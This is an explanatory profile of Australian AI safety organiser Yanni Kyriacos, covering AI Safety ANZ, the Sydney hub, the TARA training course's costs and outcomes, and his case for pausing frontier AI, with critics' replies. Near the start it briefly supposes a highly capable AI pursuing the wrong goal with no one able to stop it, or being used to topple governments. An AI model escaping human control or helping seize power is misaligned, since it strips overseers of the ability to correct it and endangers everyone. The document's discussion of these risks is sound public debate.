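# Yanni Kyriacos: organising AI safety in Australia and the case for public campaigning

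## Who is Yanni Kyriacos, and how did he organise AI safety in Australia and New Zealand?

Yanni Kyriacos is an Australian organiser and campaigner who works on the risks of artificial intelligence. He and Chris Leong founded AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AIS ANZ), a community organisation for people who work on those risks or want to. He then founded the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time training programme for the Asia-Pacific, which he now directs. He also publicly argues that developers should stop developing the most capable AI models.

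AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Kyriacos is mainly concerned with catastrophic harm, above all existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. He explained his reasoning in an email to Australian politicians, which he reposted among his quick takes. He wrote that nobody knows how to align an AI system with complex human goals and values, so a system far more capable than people may pursue the wrong goal while no one can stop it. Even if people kept control of such a system, he argued, whoever controlled it could use it to topple governments or change the world irreversibly.

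Kyriacos publishes most of his views in quick takes, which are short informal posts on the EA Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Funders in and around the movement paid for much of what he built.

Kyriacos came to AI safety from marketing. His profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, lists 14 years of experience across start-ups, media corporations, social platforms and agencies, including time as head of marketing and growth at Spark Wave, which builds start-ups. He has also sat on advisory boards, including those of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and Results Australia, which puts concerned citizens in direct contact with politicians.

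Kyriacos ranks marketing among the top three skills for anyone who wants to build a community or a movement. He uses the word in its older sense, which covers the "four Ps" of product, price, place and promotion, and includes advertising as only one part. He thinks the best place to learn it is a company that sells consumer goods to a mass market. This is a practitioner's opinion, and he doesn't compare organisers who have the training with those who lack it. His years in industry also left him unimpressed by working habits in AI safety. After meeting more than 100 people in the field over six months, he complained that many came late or unprepared, or did not come at all, and he worried about how such a movement would deal with governments. One commenter guessed that the field selects for people who care little about social norms.

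Kyriacos has written that the thought of every living thing dying painlessly overnight still feels less bad to him than existing poverty and factory farming. He works on AI safety mainly because it is so neglected.

### The case for organising at home

Australians who want a career in AI safety have often looked to the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Kyriacos thinks this harms the countries they leave. He argues that governments will soon take AI safety very seriously, but in the broadest sense of the term, which includes ethics and bias. If the people who worry about catastrophe have all moved to Britain or the United States, officials at home may conclude that catastrophic risk is not worth their attention. He therefore thinks local organisers should either keep talent in the country or bring in so many new people that the losses stop mattering.

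Part of this has held up. Australia now has an AI Safety Institute, a government body inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and one of its stated goals is to test new models. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), the Australian policy charity Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals with relevant expertise, who were excited about the institute but warned that red tape could put off the best job candidates.

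A commenter on the EA Forum doubted the argument for smaller countries. The commenter wrote that New Zealand is surely a "price-taker" in AI regulation because it has no significant resources to commit and no company building generative AI, and asked how its government would affect the technology's development. Another reader pointed to the United Nations as a way for one country's concerns to reach others.

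Ryan Kidd gave a better answer for Australia. Kidd, an Australian who co-directs the AI safety research training programme MATS, reviewed a grant application by Kyriacos in *Bridge Funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*. He suggested that Australia might act as a "middle-power" between the United States and China and help to broker treaties on AI. As a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, it might also help to track foreign projects and build coalitions. AI Safety ANZ later made a similar case for New Zealand, which was the first developed country to sign a free trade agreement with China, is also in Five Eyes, and has been nuclear-free by law since 1987. Its parliament banned military-style semi-automatic weapons within 30 days of the 2019 Christchurch attacks. These facts are good evidence that a small state can act quickly and talk to both sides, but weaker evidence that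 Washington or Beijing would listen to it about AI, so the price-taker objection still has force on that point.

Kidd and Kyriacos also differ on emigration, though neither mentions the difference. One of Kidd's reasons for funding work in Australia is that Australians can get British and American visas fairly easily and move to London or the Bay Area. MATS had by then accepted about 12 Australians, about 4% of its alumni. Kidd sees such moves as a sign that the pipeline works, while Kyriacos sees them as a loss to the local field. The two views are compatible only if local organising produces more people than leave.

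### Inform, connect, grow

AIS ANZ began as a spare-time project. Kyriacos's early 2025 funding proposal, *AI Safety – Australia & New Zealand*, gives the start date as 2022 in its summary and 2021 in its track record. Leong addressed the group's entry on a research forum, *AI Safety Australia and New Zealand*, to people "interested in preventing existential risk from AI". The two founders together normally worked less than ten hours a week on the group. They tried more than 15 kinds of event, ran at least three introductory courses and two retreats, opened chapters in Brisbane and Melbourne, and joined Good Ancestors in two grassroots campaigns.

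In May 2024 Kyriacos went full time on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an EA fund. The LTFF has since closed, and EA Funds named a Transformative AI Fund as its replacement in *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Leong moved on to other interests.

Kyriacos did market research to choose his tactics. He interviewed 35 people in the region for about an hour each, listed 15 barriers to a career in AI safety, and asked people to rate each from 0 to 5. He published the results as *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel lonely or disconnected*. Of the 37 respondents, 17 already worked in the field and 20 hoped to. The lack of well-paid local jobs ranked first (3.11) and the lack of mentorship second (3.03). People in governance felt the shortage of jobs most (3.46), while technical people felt the shortage of mentors most (3.30). Lack of local training (2.49)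 and lack of local networks (2.33) ranked in the middle, and difficulty in getting career advice ranked second from last (1.75). Kyriacos warns that he is no social scientist, and the sample is small. Still, the ranking is awkward for any community group, because a group with one employee can do little to supply the jobs people most wanted.

The model he built has three stages, and he describes each by what a member might ask for, much as a marketer would.

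The first is to inform people of what is available ("help me learn"). AIS ANZ shared jobs, courses, grants and events by newsletter, LinkedIn and Facebook, along with success stories meant to make such careers feel attainable. Between May 2024 and late March 2025, the newsletter grew from 118 subscribers to 454, the LinkedIn page from 0 followers to 749, and the Facebook group from 478 members to more than 700. Kyriacos attributes this growth to the move to full-time leadership. However, the Facebook group had already grown from 294 members to 478 between the end of the part-time phase, which he dates to 2023, and the start of his grant, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

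The second stage is to connect people with one another. Volunteers hosted monthly meetups in Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Brisbane, Auckland and Wellington, and Kyriacos reports more than 350 participants over nine months. A careers conference sold out four and a half weeks early and drew over 55 people, with a recommendation score of 89%. Eighteen people attended a trial of online networking on Zoom, which Kyriacos found extremely clunky. Four later sessions drew 43 people and had a satisfaction rate of 76%. Kyriacos led a team of 12 volunteers, and he has said that without help from EA Australia, Good Ancestors and Leong the whole project "would be insane to start".

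The aim of the third stage, grow, is to remove whatever stops a particular person from doing useful work. Kyriacos held about 75 calls in ten months, of which about 45 were for career advice, 17 were about volunteering and 13 were with possible partners. He helped people apply for grants, matched collaborators and launched TARA. He also ran question-and-answer sessions with hiring managers. One, with the legal research group LawAI, had 14 live attendees and 31 views of the recording, and he believes it contributed to more than 65 applications from the region. Another helped one candidate reach a work trial. He dropped the series because it took too much of his time.

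That work trial is the closest thing to a job in the track record. Kyriacos planned to count career transitions, but in his table of targets he left job moves as "TBC". He could report only attendance, satisfaction and "connections", and the last of these needs careful interpretation.

Kyriacos first estimated the cost of a connection from eight months of meetups in five cities. He assumed that each city drew five newcomers a month, or 200 people in total, and that each newcomer made three new acquaintances, or 600 connections. Food and drink for 40 meetups at $75 each cost $3,000 and marketing cost $600, for a total of $3,600, or $6 per connection. In his funding proposal, which covers nine months and six cities, he claims more than 700 connections for the same $3,600. That is about $5.14 each, which he cautiously gives as at most $6.

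Nobody counted the 700 connections, and the figure works out at two for each of the 350 participants, where the earlier calculation assumed three. The number of participants is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one, because one extra month and a sixth city would have to account for 150 more people. The cost also excludes the organiser's time. Suppose the meetups took a tenth of Kyriacos's time, valued at the $96,000 a year he requested for the following year. Nine months would then add $7,200, and the cost per connection would triple to about $15. That is still cheap if a connection is worth something. But the argument for AIS ANZ is that acquaintances lead to careers, careers to useful research or policy, and those to a lower chance of catastrophe, and the figures cover only the acquaintances.

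### The Sydney hub

Kyriacos wrote that the interviews behind the survey had "a tinge of sadness to them", and they pushed him towards opening a shared office. Two-thirds of respondents sometimes or often felt lonely or disconnected. A shared office might help with that, and it would also make independent research a more practical way to earn a living.

Early in 2025 Kyriacos asked for $5,167 on Manifund to rent eight desks for March and April at the Sydney Knowledge Hub, a centre for research companies inside the University of Sydney. A full year would cost $31,002. The centre offered to pay half the running costs and wanted to spend about $100,000 fitting out the room. Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence, which he called Australia's two largest AI safety organisations, already worked there. His targets for the first year were at least 30 members, 100 new connections and five joint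 projects or job changes that would not otherwise have happened.

Kidd, who had a budget to give away through Manifund, paid the whole sum. He thought the local talent was strong and the price very low, and Kyriacos's operations and marketing had impressed him. Shared offices had also worked well elsewhere, and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research had both developed in them. He acknowledged that the money would last only two months and that Sydney might not have enough good people to fill the office. He also noted that the university ranked only 69th in the world for computer science and, as far as he knew, had no dedicated AI safety group. Kidd disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to AIS ANZ and had spoken at its careers conference.

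The hub continued after its first funding ended, but under new leadership. Hunter Jay and Zac Broeren now run it as the Sydney AI Safety Space, in the inner suburb of Chippendale. It received a $38,000 grant from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in June 2025, and $10,000 from Brayden McLean of the AI company Anthropic a year later. Membership rose from 10 in June 2025 to 17 in April 2026, and the directors have since said it is over 20. This is below Kyriacos's target of 30, though his target counted everyone who joined during a year.

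Three researchers who had been working separately in the office came together in Lyptus Research, which drew notice for measuring how long a hacking task AI systems can complete. Jay, who sits on Lyptus's board, claims only "some credit" for the space. Leong returned to co-run a fellowship from the office. Staff of the Australian AI Safety Institute also work there, which is close to what Kyriacos had hoped for when he wrote about seats at the table. All this partly answers Kidd's doubt about talent. The first danger the directors name is the old one, that members will leave for San Francisco.

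### The 2025 appeal and what followed

By late March 2025, Kyriacos's own grant had about two months left, and he posted an urgent appeal on Manifund for $121,070, enough for one more year: $96,000 for a director's salary and $25,070 for marketing and events. Without it, he wrote, AIS ANZ would have to end full-time work and rely on volunteers. He compared the salary with the pay for six posts elsewhere in the field, which ranged from $70,000 to $180,000.

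The appeal seems to have failed, at least on Manifund, where Kyriacos received one donation for the hub ($5,167) and one for TARA ($14,901), but none for the running costs of AIS ANZ. By 2026 the organisation had a new director, Michael Kerrison, and a grant for salaries and overheads from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker close to effective altruism. The grant was "over 100K for 1.5 years" (currency not stated). It is unclear how AIS ANZ managed between the two grants.

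Under Kerrison it has put more into New Zealand, where Emma Humphrey works for it part time. On 4 and 5 July 2026 it held the country's first AI safety conference, in Christchurch. Humphrey's *1 Year Lease* puts attendance at 80. This time attendees were asked about connections, and Humphrey reports that everyone who answered the survey had made at least one and more than 60% had made six or more. This suggests that Kyriacos's assumption of two or three per newcomer was not too high, although a two-day conference gives people far longer to meet than an evening in a pub. Humphrey returned about a third of a $5,000 travel fund because the money came too late for her to find enough suitable applicants.

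AIS ANZ has also continued its political work. Before submissions to a parliamentary committee on AI closed on 14 September 2026, it assembled an online panel to help members of the public write them. The old hub streamed the panel with pizza, as advertised in Sydney AI Safety Space's *Sydney Watch Party*.

Kyriacos no longer runs either body. He kept one project, TARA, which he had conceived as an offshoot of AIS ANZ. *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)!* describes his plan to run it every year from February and to recruit at the careers conference each November.

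## How does the training programme he founded work, and what have its graduates done?

TARA teaches programmers the practical skills of AI safety research on Saturdays in their home cities, so they can keep their jobs or continue their degrees. Its organisers saw a gap between introductory courses, such as those of the training organisation BlueDot Impact, which teach the main ideas largely through discussion, and research fellowships such as MATS, which are meant for people who already have technical experience. Few courses teach research engineering, which means writing the code that trains a model, examines its inner workings or tests its behaviour.

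The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) does teach it, full time, over five weeks in London. According to the *ARENA 7.0 Call for Applicants*, it covers travel, housing and meals but pays no stipend, and it prefers people who can attend everything except the optional first week. An engineer in Brisbane would therefore need five weeks away from work and family. Places are also scarce. The *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report* (2026) records about 370 applications for 30 places in the January 2026 round. For the next round, Joly Scriven (2026), in *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report*, counts 571 applications and 27 people starting the course.

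In his funding proposal, Kyriacos argued that ARENA was out of reach for most Australians and New Zealanders. He considered a similar residential course locally, but flights and housing would have made it five to ten times as expensive. Australia did not yet have its AI Safety Institute, but he expected one, and he had noticed that such institutes elsewhere seemed to prefer technical recruits. He thought a rigorous local course would supply some and show the government that the local field was serious.

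Ryan Kidd, who later paid for the Sydney hub, gave the full US$14,901 Kyriacos had requested. He had met students and software engineers at Australian conferences who wanted ARENA's material but could not take a month off to go to Britain.

### A Saturday at TARA

Sessions in the first round ran from 9:30 to 5:00 and opened with an hour's lecture. Participants then worked through exercises in pairs, taking turns to write and review the code, and changed partners every week. A teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, helped participants in both cities remotely.

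The exercises came from ARENA, with its permission. TARA covers roughly one ARENA day per week, and at that pace the whole ARENA curriculum would take 25 weeks. The organisers chose 11 weeks of it:

- Weeks 1 to 3 covered foundations, including neural networks and the methods for training them.
- Weeks 4 to 8 covered transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs internally.
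- Weeks 9 to 11 covered evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

Participants spent the last three weeks on a project of their choice. Zac Broeren, for example, studied a chess-playing model. He used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, and altered the model's activity to see what changed.

To discourage people from dropping out, the organisers took a bond of A$150 from each participant. Anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project got back A$165. Before the project phase, participants studied for an average of 3 hours and 25 minutes a week outside the Saturday sessions. Including those sessions, they spent about 11 hours a week on the programme, near the bottom of the 10 to 15 that Kyriacos had planned.

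The TARA pilot spent five of its 11 taught weeks on transformers and interpretability, whereas ARENA spends one week in five on them. This emphasis may become outdated. Interpretability was the favourite topic at ARENA 8.0, but Scriven records that one participant asked whether it still deserved so much time, given the industry's changing priorities. Agentic coding workflows, in which AI agents do much of the programming, were among the most common requests for new material.

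### The 2025 pilot

The pilot ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. Nelson Gardner-Challis and Ruben Castaing helped to run it and wrote up the results, with assistance from Kyriacos and Wilhelm. The organisers announced the course only about seven weeks before it began. They admitted 21 of the 46 applicants (46%) without interviewing anyone. ARENA 8.0 admitted fewer than 5%, so TARA's participants were a much less selected group.

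Nineteen of the 21 participants finished, a completion rate of about 90%. Kyriacos had aimed for 25 participants and a rate of 80%. The 19 gave an average score of 9.43 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend the course. Fifteen were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before, six of them much more so. One was less motivated, mainly because the material was hard. The two people who left did not take the final survey, so the results are probably slightly too positive.

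TARA advertised these results less carefully when it recruited for 2026, announcing that 94% of participants would recommend the course and that 89% were more motivated. The 94% looks like the average score of 9.43 misreported as a share of people. The 89% doesn't match the original survey, in which 15 of 19 respondents (79%) were more motivated.

The organisers also asked how likely participants would have been to complete the ARENA curriculum on their own. The average answer was 41.8%, and nine of the 19 said 30% or less. Taken literally, the average means that about eight of them would have completed it without TARA. These were guesses by people who had just finished a course they liked, and they concerned a longer curriculum than the one TARA taught. But an ARENA participant whom Scriven quotes similarly said that the course mattered less for speed than for "the structure and motivation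 for it to actually happen". Meeting other people weekly can provide much of that structure and motivation, and costs far less than a month in London.

Gardner-Challis and Castaing acknowledged faults in the course. The changing pairs often put people of very different skill together, and some felt held back or found their partner disengaged. The organisers thought that coding tests and interviews would help. They had left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for lack of time, and several participants wished it had been included. The preparatory week was rushed. The organisers concluded that 14 weeks was a good length, though only 37% of the group found it about right, while 37% found it a little too long and 26% a little too short.

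They also admitted that they gave too little support after the course. Graduates got resources and informal advice, but no firm next step towards a fellowship or a job. ARENA, in London, has an advantage here that a Saturday course can't easily copy. It takes place among working researchers in the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI, whereas TARA's Melbourne group met at the office of Bellroy, a wallet and bag company. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0, 21 gave the London setting full marks. According to Scriven, two of them were in hiring processes that came directly from being there.

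### What the pilot cost

The pilot cost A$18,880, out of a budget of A$22,856. That comes to A$899 for each of the 21 participants, or about A$994 for each of the 19 who finished. Most of the expenses were fixed. The organisers estimated that each additional participant would cost about A$382, until they needed a second teaching assistant.

These figures don't include venue hire or the organisers' pay. Both venues were free, although Kyriacos had budgeted US$3,380 for rooms in case they weren't. The organisers either volunteered or were paid from other grants, and Kyriacos himself was living on his Long-Term Future Fund grant at the time. After a reader commented on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, the organisers added a note that the cost per participant "would otherwise be much higher". One of them said the format is really 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person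 fellowship, though the pilot might look more than 20 times cheaper. If A$899 is a twentieth of the price of a fellowship, a fellowship costs about A$18,000, and the full cost of a TARA place is roughly between A$1,200 and A$3,600.

ARENA's funding gives a rough check. In 2025 the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving awarded ARENA £817,200, or about US$1 million (Open Philanthropy, *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025). That is 67 times the budget of the TARA pilot, but it appears to have paid for several courses. An earlier ARENA round, which is easier to compare, had 33 participants. A reader of its results matched it to a grant of £245,895, which would be about £7,450 per participant, or a little over A$14,000. On these numbers, TARA is perhaps 4 to 12 times cheaper per person once everyone is paid. It also has fewer teaching days, with 14 Saturdays compared with up to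 25 weekdays at ARENA. TARA's organisers believe it keeps at least 70% of the quality, but they have not measured this.

### What the graduates did next

When the organisers published their results, one graduate had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time work in AI safety because of their projects. Another was turning a project into a paper on using linear probes to remove knowledge of bioweapons from language models.

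When TARA followed up after six months, 29% had won places on competitive fellowships, such as LASR Labs and SPAR, which pairs newcomers with research mentors, and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. TARA gave no head counts. The percentages can't be out of the 19 finishers, because no whole number of people out of 19 comes to 29%, but five out of 17 would fit. The two groups may overlap, so the percentages can't safely be added. Two pieces of research from the project phase had been published by then. Kyriacos had hoped that more than a quarter of the projects would be of publishable quality, which for 19 finishers means at least five.

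His main target was for more than half of participants to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. By mid-2026 TARA was advertising that 60% of the 2025 graduates it had surveyed (nine of 15) had secured "a fellowship or AI safety role" within a year. If none of the four untracked graduates had done so, the share would be nine of 19, or 47%; if all four had, it would be 68%. People with good news tend to answer surveys more readily, so the true share is probably closer to 47%.

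Even the 60% does not show that TARA met the target, because the target counted only roles, not fellowships, which are usually a few months of further training or supervised research. But TARA's organisers now describe it as preparation for programmes like MATS and LASR, and by that standard a fellowship is a success. The original target may have been wrong for a part-time course that people take before they are ready for a job.

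Nobody knows what TARA's graduates would have done without it, so a simple count of those working in AI safety can mislead. At the end of ARENA 8.0, a five-week course, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but Scriven notes that all six had received their offers before the course began. TARA's first group included software engineers and academic machine-learning researchers, some of whom may already have been on their way into the field.

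TARA could roughly gauge the course's effect by comparing its graduates with the 25 people it turned away in 2025. The organisers presumably chose the stronger applicants, so the comparison would exaggerate the effect, but it would still be better evidence than a count of graduates alone.

When Kidd funded the pilot, he also warned in his comment on Kyriacos's proposal that any course that trains machine-learning engineers may end up supplying capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Kyriacos strongly objects to such jobs. Kidd's remedy was to select people for their values as well as their skill, which is hard to do from written applications alone. ARENA uses interviews, and one of its two main criteria is also how likely a candidate is to work on safety. TARA's published outcomes cover fellowships and safety roles, so they would not show whether any graduates had gone on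 to build more capable models.

### Expansion across the Asia-Pacific

TARA grew quickly in 2026. It accepted about 75 people in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore for that year's first round, scheduled from 7 March to 13 June. It had also hoped to include Taipei. TARA added reinforcement learning to its topics, which addressed one of the complaints about the pilot. Each teaching assistant was to look after about 26 people in two cities.

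Broeren, the graduate with the chess project, became technical programme manager and also runs the Sydney AI Safety Space. It is unclear whether TARA counts his job as manager among its nine successes. Gardner-Challis, Wilhelm and Kidd stayed on as advisers.

Applications for that round were due to close in January, but TARA was still advertising nine places shortly before a new deadline of 1 March. Late withdrawals may explain some of the vacancies, but TARA also seems to have had too few suitable applicants, at least in some cities, whereas ARENA received 571 applications. The organisers had already written after the pilot that the best way to raise the standard of participants was to attract more applicants, which is the kind of marketing problem Kyriacos had worked on in his earlier career.

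By the summer, TARA was reporting a recommendation score of 90%, and 95% of participants were very or extremely satisfied with how it was run. Everyone who finished the pilot had been that satisfied, so the 95% must include people from the larger round. Satisfaction therefore seems to have dropped only slightly as the programme expanded.

For the second round of 2026, with applications due by 26 July, TARA considered up to twelve cities, adding Auckland, Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad to the seven in its earlier plan. The final choice would depend on where it found enough strong applicants. It offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. Over 14 weeks that is A$14,560 per teacher, or A$560 per participant if each teacher again has 26 participants. Teaching alone would then cost well over half of what the pilot spent in total per participant.

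The organisers think TARA could eventually train more than 1,000 people a year. Two rounds the size of the one in early 2026 would train about 150. Growth on that scale would face the obstacle that ranked first in Kyriacos's survey, the lack of well-paid AI safety jobs in the region. TARA can make people better candidates for those jobs, but each graduate adds to the competition for them.

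## Why does he want frontier AI development paused, and what do critics answer?

Kyriacos gives two reasons for halting work on more capable frontier models. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, unless the world has agreed to it. He also argues that the chance of an existential catastrophe is too high for development to continue. He rarely distinguishes the two reasons, but they imply different conditions for ending a pause.

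### Consent and risk

Kyriacos's forum profile opens with an argument about consent. In April 2024 he wrote there that creating superintelligent agents "without a worldwide referendum is ethically unjustifiable", and that there should be a global moratorium until people reach a consensus on whether to create them. In a separate quick take, he objected that people like Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, are pursuing their goal without the consent of all governments and their populations.

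These are three different standards. A referendum usually needs a majority, a consensus needs far more, and requiring every government's consent gives each one a veto. Kyriacos does not explain which he means or how a referendum would work. Someone would have to write the question, run the vote in countries without free elections, and decide whether a defeated proposal could come back five years later.

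The consent argument has the advantage of not needing an estimate of danger, because even a perfectly safe superintelligence would transform the lives of people who never had a say in it. But nobody held a world vote on the internet, and few people think its inventors did wrong. Superintelligence presumably differs because its effects could be irreversible and nobody could opt out of them, so the argument still depends on a judgment about how serious those effects would be.

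Kyriacos (2023) made the risk argument in an August 2023 EA Forum post, *Am I taking crazy pills?* He complained that many EAs seemed content for development to continue although nobody had shown that the existential risk was below about 0.1%, and he asked for the best reasons not to push for an indefinite pause. He never defended the 0.1% figure, but it is not extravagantly cautious, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths in a population of about 8 billion.

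It would be difficult to prove that superintelligence meets this safety standard. Aviation regulators can estimate the chance of a crash from millions of past flights, but superintelligence has no such record, and Kyriacos does not name anyone who could certify an estimate of its risk. If the standard were applied strictly, development might never resume.

The two rules can also conflict. If voters approved superintelligence while experts put the risk at 5%, the consent rule would let developers go ahead and the risk rule would stop them. The reverse would happen if researchers showed that the risk was 0.01% and voters still refused. The rules differ in scope too, since the 2023 question concerned AI capabilities in general and the referendum concerns only superintelligence.

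One solution is to ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* presents an October 2025 statement whose signatories call for this. Kyriacos's profile includes only the condition of public support.

His 2024 profile also said that "we already have AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which he has defined as AI with cognitive abilities at or above human level. The remark was still there in February 2025 but is missing from the 2026 version, which accompanies his recruitment post *TARA Round 1, 2026* (2026). He gives no reason for the change. The remark was hard to reconcile with a quick take in which he expected AGI "soon". If AGI already existed, superintelligence would be the next step, so dropping the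 remark makes the call for a moratorium sound slightly less urgent but easier to defend.

### The exchange of August 2023

A forum user called Larks gave the shortest answer to the 2023 question, and it received about as many votes as the question. Larks suspected that most EAs who worry about existential risk would press a magic button to pause AI worldwide, but this is very different from thinking that campaigning for a pause is the best use of their time. On this view, Kyriacos had mistaken a disagreement about tactics for indifference to the danger.

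Another user, Pato, asked Kyriacos where he got his impression of EAs. He pointed to the lack of discussion of a pause on the forum, in podcasts and on Twitter, to the "dismal success rate" of grant requests for such work, and to "vibe". The first two are evidence that EAs were not campaigning, which Larks had not denied, but they do not show that EAs wanted development to continue.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had compiled a series of posts on slowing AI, agreed about the button but questioned whether campaigners could bring about a pause. He also argued that a partial success could be worse than none. A slowdown might cover only some countries, end too early, be easy to evade, or bind only the leading or most careful companies. In each case, less careful developers would gain ground and more companies would end up close together at the front, making it harder for any of them to hold back.

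He also worried about what happens when a pause ends. Chips would keep improving and accumulating during the pause, so developers could then jump to a much larger training run than any before. This is called a compute overhang. A contributor to the forum discussion *Will someone write about the symbolic importance of the ask* warned that the term is ambiguous, but it most often refers to how far companies could quickly scale up their largest training run. A sudden jump is dangerous because researchers get no chance to study the models in between.

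In reply, Kyriacos asked Stein-Perlman to say more about tractability. He was less worried about a crowded field, because the leading companies were so far ahead and he expected very powerful AI within about ten years. He also feared that Stein-Perlman was asking for a perfect strategy or nothing. He thought a moderate success would show that campaigners had found a strategy that worked and could be scaled up.

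Stein-Perlman replied briefly that changing the world is harder than pressing a button, so even someone who wants a slowdown has to compare campaigning with whatever else they could do. He thought DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had only a small lead over Meta, Inflection and others. He gave even odds of human-level AI within nine years, a forecast no more relaxed than Kyriacos's. He partly agreed on the third point. He liked early wins that led towards global monitoring of computing power, oversight of large training runs with tests for dangerous capabilities, and perhaps a cap on computing power. But he feared that most early wins from campaigning for a pause would not lead there, and he asked twice for a specific proposal, including who would pause and under what rules.

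Stein-Perlman was more convincing on the second point. Ten years is ample time for a competitor to close a gap of a year or two, and a pause that binds only the leaders gives it more time. On the third, Kyriacos's instinct is reasonable for a campaigner, because movements often grow from small victories, but it works only if the first victory makes the next one easier. A national pause that sent research abroad could instead discredit the idea of pausing. Kyriacos never supplied the rules that Stein-Perlman asked for, and the objections to partial pauses are hard to answer without them.

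An indefinite pause would get harder to enforce over time. Training a model to a given standard takes fewer computers as chips and methods improve, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of them. Governments could enforce a ban for a few years by tracking large data centres, but enforcing it for decades might require surveillance that many supporters of a pause would find frightening.

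### More advocacy, red lines and deployment

Kyriacos later made a more modest case, writing that five times as much advocacy for a pause "would be great" and that in 12 months he might decide there had been enough. He added that people should not feel locked into a view, and that anyone who starts to feel part of a tribe should take it as a warning. Like Larks, he was now arguing about where the next hour of work should go. But he did not compare advocacy with other uses of that hour, or say what he would look at after the 12 months.

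He also asked people to write down personal red lines, in the form "when AI can do X in Y way", at which they would become extremely worried or call for a pause. He was reacting to a post about a new AI capability that he expected readers to dismiss. He thinks people cannot feel exponential progress, so each new ability soon seems ordinary and they point to something AI still can't do. Writing down a red line makes this harder, but the line isn't binding, and people can still decide that it hasn't quite been crossed.

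In a more radical change, Kyriacos suggested that if we judge transformative AI by its effects on society, the models of the time were already enough, and the question was what would happen when people used them a thousand times more widely. A pause would then have to cover deployment as well as development, and controls on computing power might no longer be a good tool. This would extend the demand from a handful of companies to every hospital, bank and shop that wants to use a model. Neither of his stopping rules fits such a pause well, because people may lose their jobs to a system that is not superintelligent and has no realistic chance of killing everyone.

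### Working for the companies

Kyriacos's sharpest criticism of the EA movement is that its institutions help staff the companies he wants to stop. His main target is 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on high-impact careers and runs a widely used job board.

In *I have a some questions for the people at 80,000 Hours*, Kyriacos (2024) drew on his marketing background to ask whether the charity creates a "halo effect" when it recommends jobs at the big AI companies, with its good reputation leading job seekers, investors and users to assume the companies are doing nothing wrong. He also asked whether such an effect does harm and, if so, whether the benefit of having safety-minded employees inside the companies outweighs it. He thought anyone unsure whether it does should not create the halo.

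Tyler Johnston replied that 80,000 Hours writes frankly about the harm AI companies could do, so few readers would come away with a higher opinion of them. Its summary of whether to work at one was "it's complicated". Kyriacos answered that most people never read that far and form an impression from glancing at a page and seeing two names together. Another commenter, Rebecca, objected to his term "brand partnerships". She pointed out that the job board also lists government jobs, and nobody thinks 80,000 Hours has a partnership with Singapore. Kyriacos offered to drop the term but stood by his argument.

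Neither side had data, but a survey experiment could settle much of the dispute by showing one group an OpenAI vacancy on the board and another group the same vacancy elsewhere, then asking both about the company. Five months later, after bad news about OpenAI, Johnston wrote that Kyriacos had been "directionally correct". He now thought recommending jobs there had been a worse mistake than he had realised, but he was still unsure about security and safety roles.

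Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless and of neglecting serious safety work. The board's manager replied that listing a job does not endorse the employer, and that the board had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. Kyriacos thought such fine distinctions were the problem. He had learned in advertising that a bland television commercial for a car can do little harm, while a personalised email that gets the name wrong annoys people. He thought advice to take only certain jobs at a dangerous company, with a list of caveats, was over-targeted in the same way, and he expected it to end badly for some young people.

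He had made the point as satire on April Fools' Day 2024, with a mock advertisement for a safety engineer at the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The successful candidate would test lethal weapons "to ensure their safety", appear on podcasts, and work with independent auditors who used to be employees. Applicants had to be certain they would never want to move into weapons development. The pay was seven times what a charity would offer. The joke about pay still applied in June 2026, when Effective Altruism's opportunity board listed an OpenAI safety role at $288,000 to $320,000 plus equity.

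One reader found the Lockheed analogy weak because the company also makes GPS satellites, which have done enormous good, so the value of working there depends on the job. 80,000 Hours defends its listings in roughly the same way. But the reader also raised a doubt about this defence: if a conscientious engineer takes the good job, the person who would otherwise have had it may move to a harmful one in the same company.

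Kyriacos is harsher about capabilities work, writing that anyone who does it at a big AI company is "either extremely confused or callous", though he also asked what he was missing. Linch, who worked on the fund that paid Kyriacos's salary, replied that some of these people think the risk is low and care mainly about those alive today, so for them curing cancer a year sooner could justify quite a bit of existential risk. Kyriacos would accept this only from someone who put the risk below about 0.01%, a tenth of his 2023 threshold.

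A rough calculation supports Linch here. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, which equals the expected deaths from a 0.12% chance of killing everyone now alive, twelve times Kyriacos's limit. But by the same calculation, it is wrong to do capabilities work while believing the risk is 5 or 10%, and Linch himself thought many of these employees did not act as though their work was as serious as they claimed.

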